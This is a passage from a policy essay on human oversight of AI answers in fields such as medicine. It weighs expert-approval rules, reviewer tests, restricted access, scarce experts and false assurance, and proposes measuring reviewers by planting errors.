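In the example, the share of errors caught is about 9 percentage points higher among people who pass the test than among licence holders. Choosing the test over the licence would prevent about 17 errors per 1,000 answers if the AI is wrong on 20% of them, but only three or four if it is wrong on 4%. The choice between them matters less as the AI improves, if people's catch rates stay the same.

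Keeping people from using AI also does more harm as models improve. Suppose people who work without AI get 70% of these questions right. Relying on an unchecked AI that is right 80% of the time would give them 10 more correct answers per 100 questions. Relying on one that is right 96% of the time would give them 26 more. For ordinary questions, this is a reason to relax expertise requirements for users as AI gets more accurate.

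The argument is weaker where one mistake can kill, because a few fatal answers can barely change an average error rate. It also assumes that people keep using the AI for the same tasks, but Utah's pilots moved from drug renewals to first prescriptions within ten months. As models gain new abilities, regulators could relax restrictions on tasks with a good record while starting each new task under close review.

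A good record applies only to a particular version of the model. An update can fix old errors and introduce new ones, so the count of reviewed patients should restart, at least in part, after a major change. The test for reviewers would also need new errors from the current model, because a reviewer who passed a test built from an old model's obvious mistakes might miss a newer model's subtle ones.

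Requiring an expert's approval can also become harmful once the AI's error rate falls below that expert's break-even rate. A rule could keep the check and avoid this harm if the expert's objection sent the case to a second person, or prompted a quick look at a reference source, instead of automatically replacing the AI's answer.

### People on the wrong side of the gate

People barred from an AI tool reserved for experts may not see an expert instead. Some will use an unrestricted tool, and others will go without help. Suppose a chatbot for clinicians is wrong on 2% of questions and a general one on 6%. The restriction keeps 1,000 patients from using the clinicians' chatbot, and 700 of them ask the general one a question each. They get 42 wrong answers instead of the 14 they would have got from the clinicians' chatbot. The other 300 either see a clinician or get no answer. The restriction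 makes patients safer only if enough of the 300 see a clinician, or if people rely less on the general chatbot because they trust it less.

Going without help can also be dangerous. Medical Economics gives the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic's co-founder, who has a commercial interest, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medication as prescribed accounts for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States.

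Supporters of expertise requirements may reply that ordinary users do not check what AI tells them. Kelley and colleagues' American survey of 1,503 people, conducted in May 2025 and published in September 2026, gives a mixed picture. In 669 of 890 usable answers to an open question, or about three quarters, people said they check at least sometimes. Only 13% said they always check, and 24% said they rarely or never do. A quarter described comparing the output with another source.

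All of this is self-reported, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Some replies also show why checking can fail. About 11% check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, but the methotrexate answer would not look suspicious to the arthritis patient or contradict anything they know. Others wrote that they stopped checking once they came to trust the AI. If many people do this, checking will decline as models improve, with or without a gate.

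The survey also suggests an option less burdensome than restricting access. People disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes but responded well to advice to verify the result, and some wanted to know how. A chatbot that answered a methotrexate question could add that arthritis patients normally take the drug once a week and link to the regulator's warning. That would give the patient a reason to check her bottle, and she could notice the problem without any expertise.

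### Too few experts

A rule that requires expert approval works badly when experts are scarce. The Utah Department of Commerce reports that most of the state's counties have a shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. If a psychiatrist had to approve every AI-assisted prescription renewal, many of these residents would still be waiting.

The scarcity of experts is a reason to choose more carefully what they check. Legion's pilot, for example, uses physicians heavily for the first 1,250 requests and lightly afterwards. A test could also find good reviewers whom a licence requirement would exclude. In the invented example, the test admits 50 more good reviewers than the licence requirement does, though somebody would have to supervise those without professional training.

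Letting only senior staff use AI or approve its work can also create a shortage of experts, because juniors get less practice at finding its mistakes and fewer of them will later be ready for promotion. A rule requiring senior approval could carry less of this risk if juniors checked the work first and then saw what the seniors had caught.

### False assurance

Such rules may also make people feel safer than they are. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it. The user may check less because an expert will review the result, and the expert may check less because the user has already approved it. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, had AI policies but still submitted false citations to a court.

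IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight to competent people. The chart shows who is responsible, but not how many errors they find. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess oversight requirements, which depend on how people behave as well as on how the system works.

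A hospital can measure part of that behaviour by planting errors in a reviewer's ordinary work. If it planted 50 over a year and the reviewer caught 20, the reviewer's true catch rate would probably lie between about 27% and 55%. Even with such a wide range, the hospital could conclude that the reviewer often misses errors of the kind it planted. It could then decide whether to train the reviewer, add an automatic check, or stop counting the review as a safeguard.
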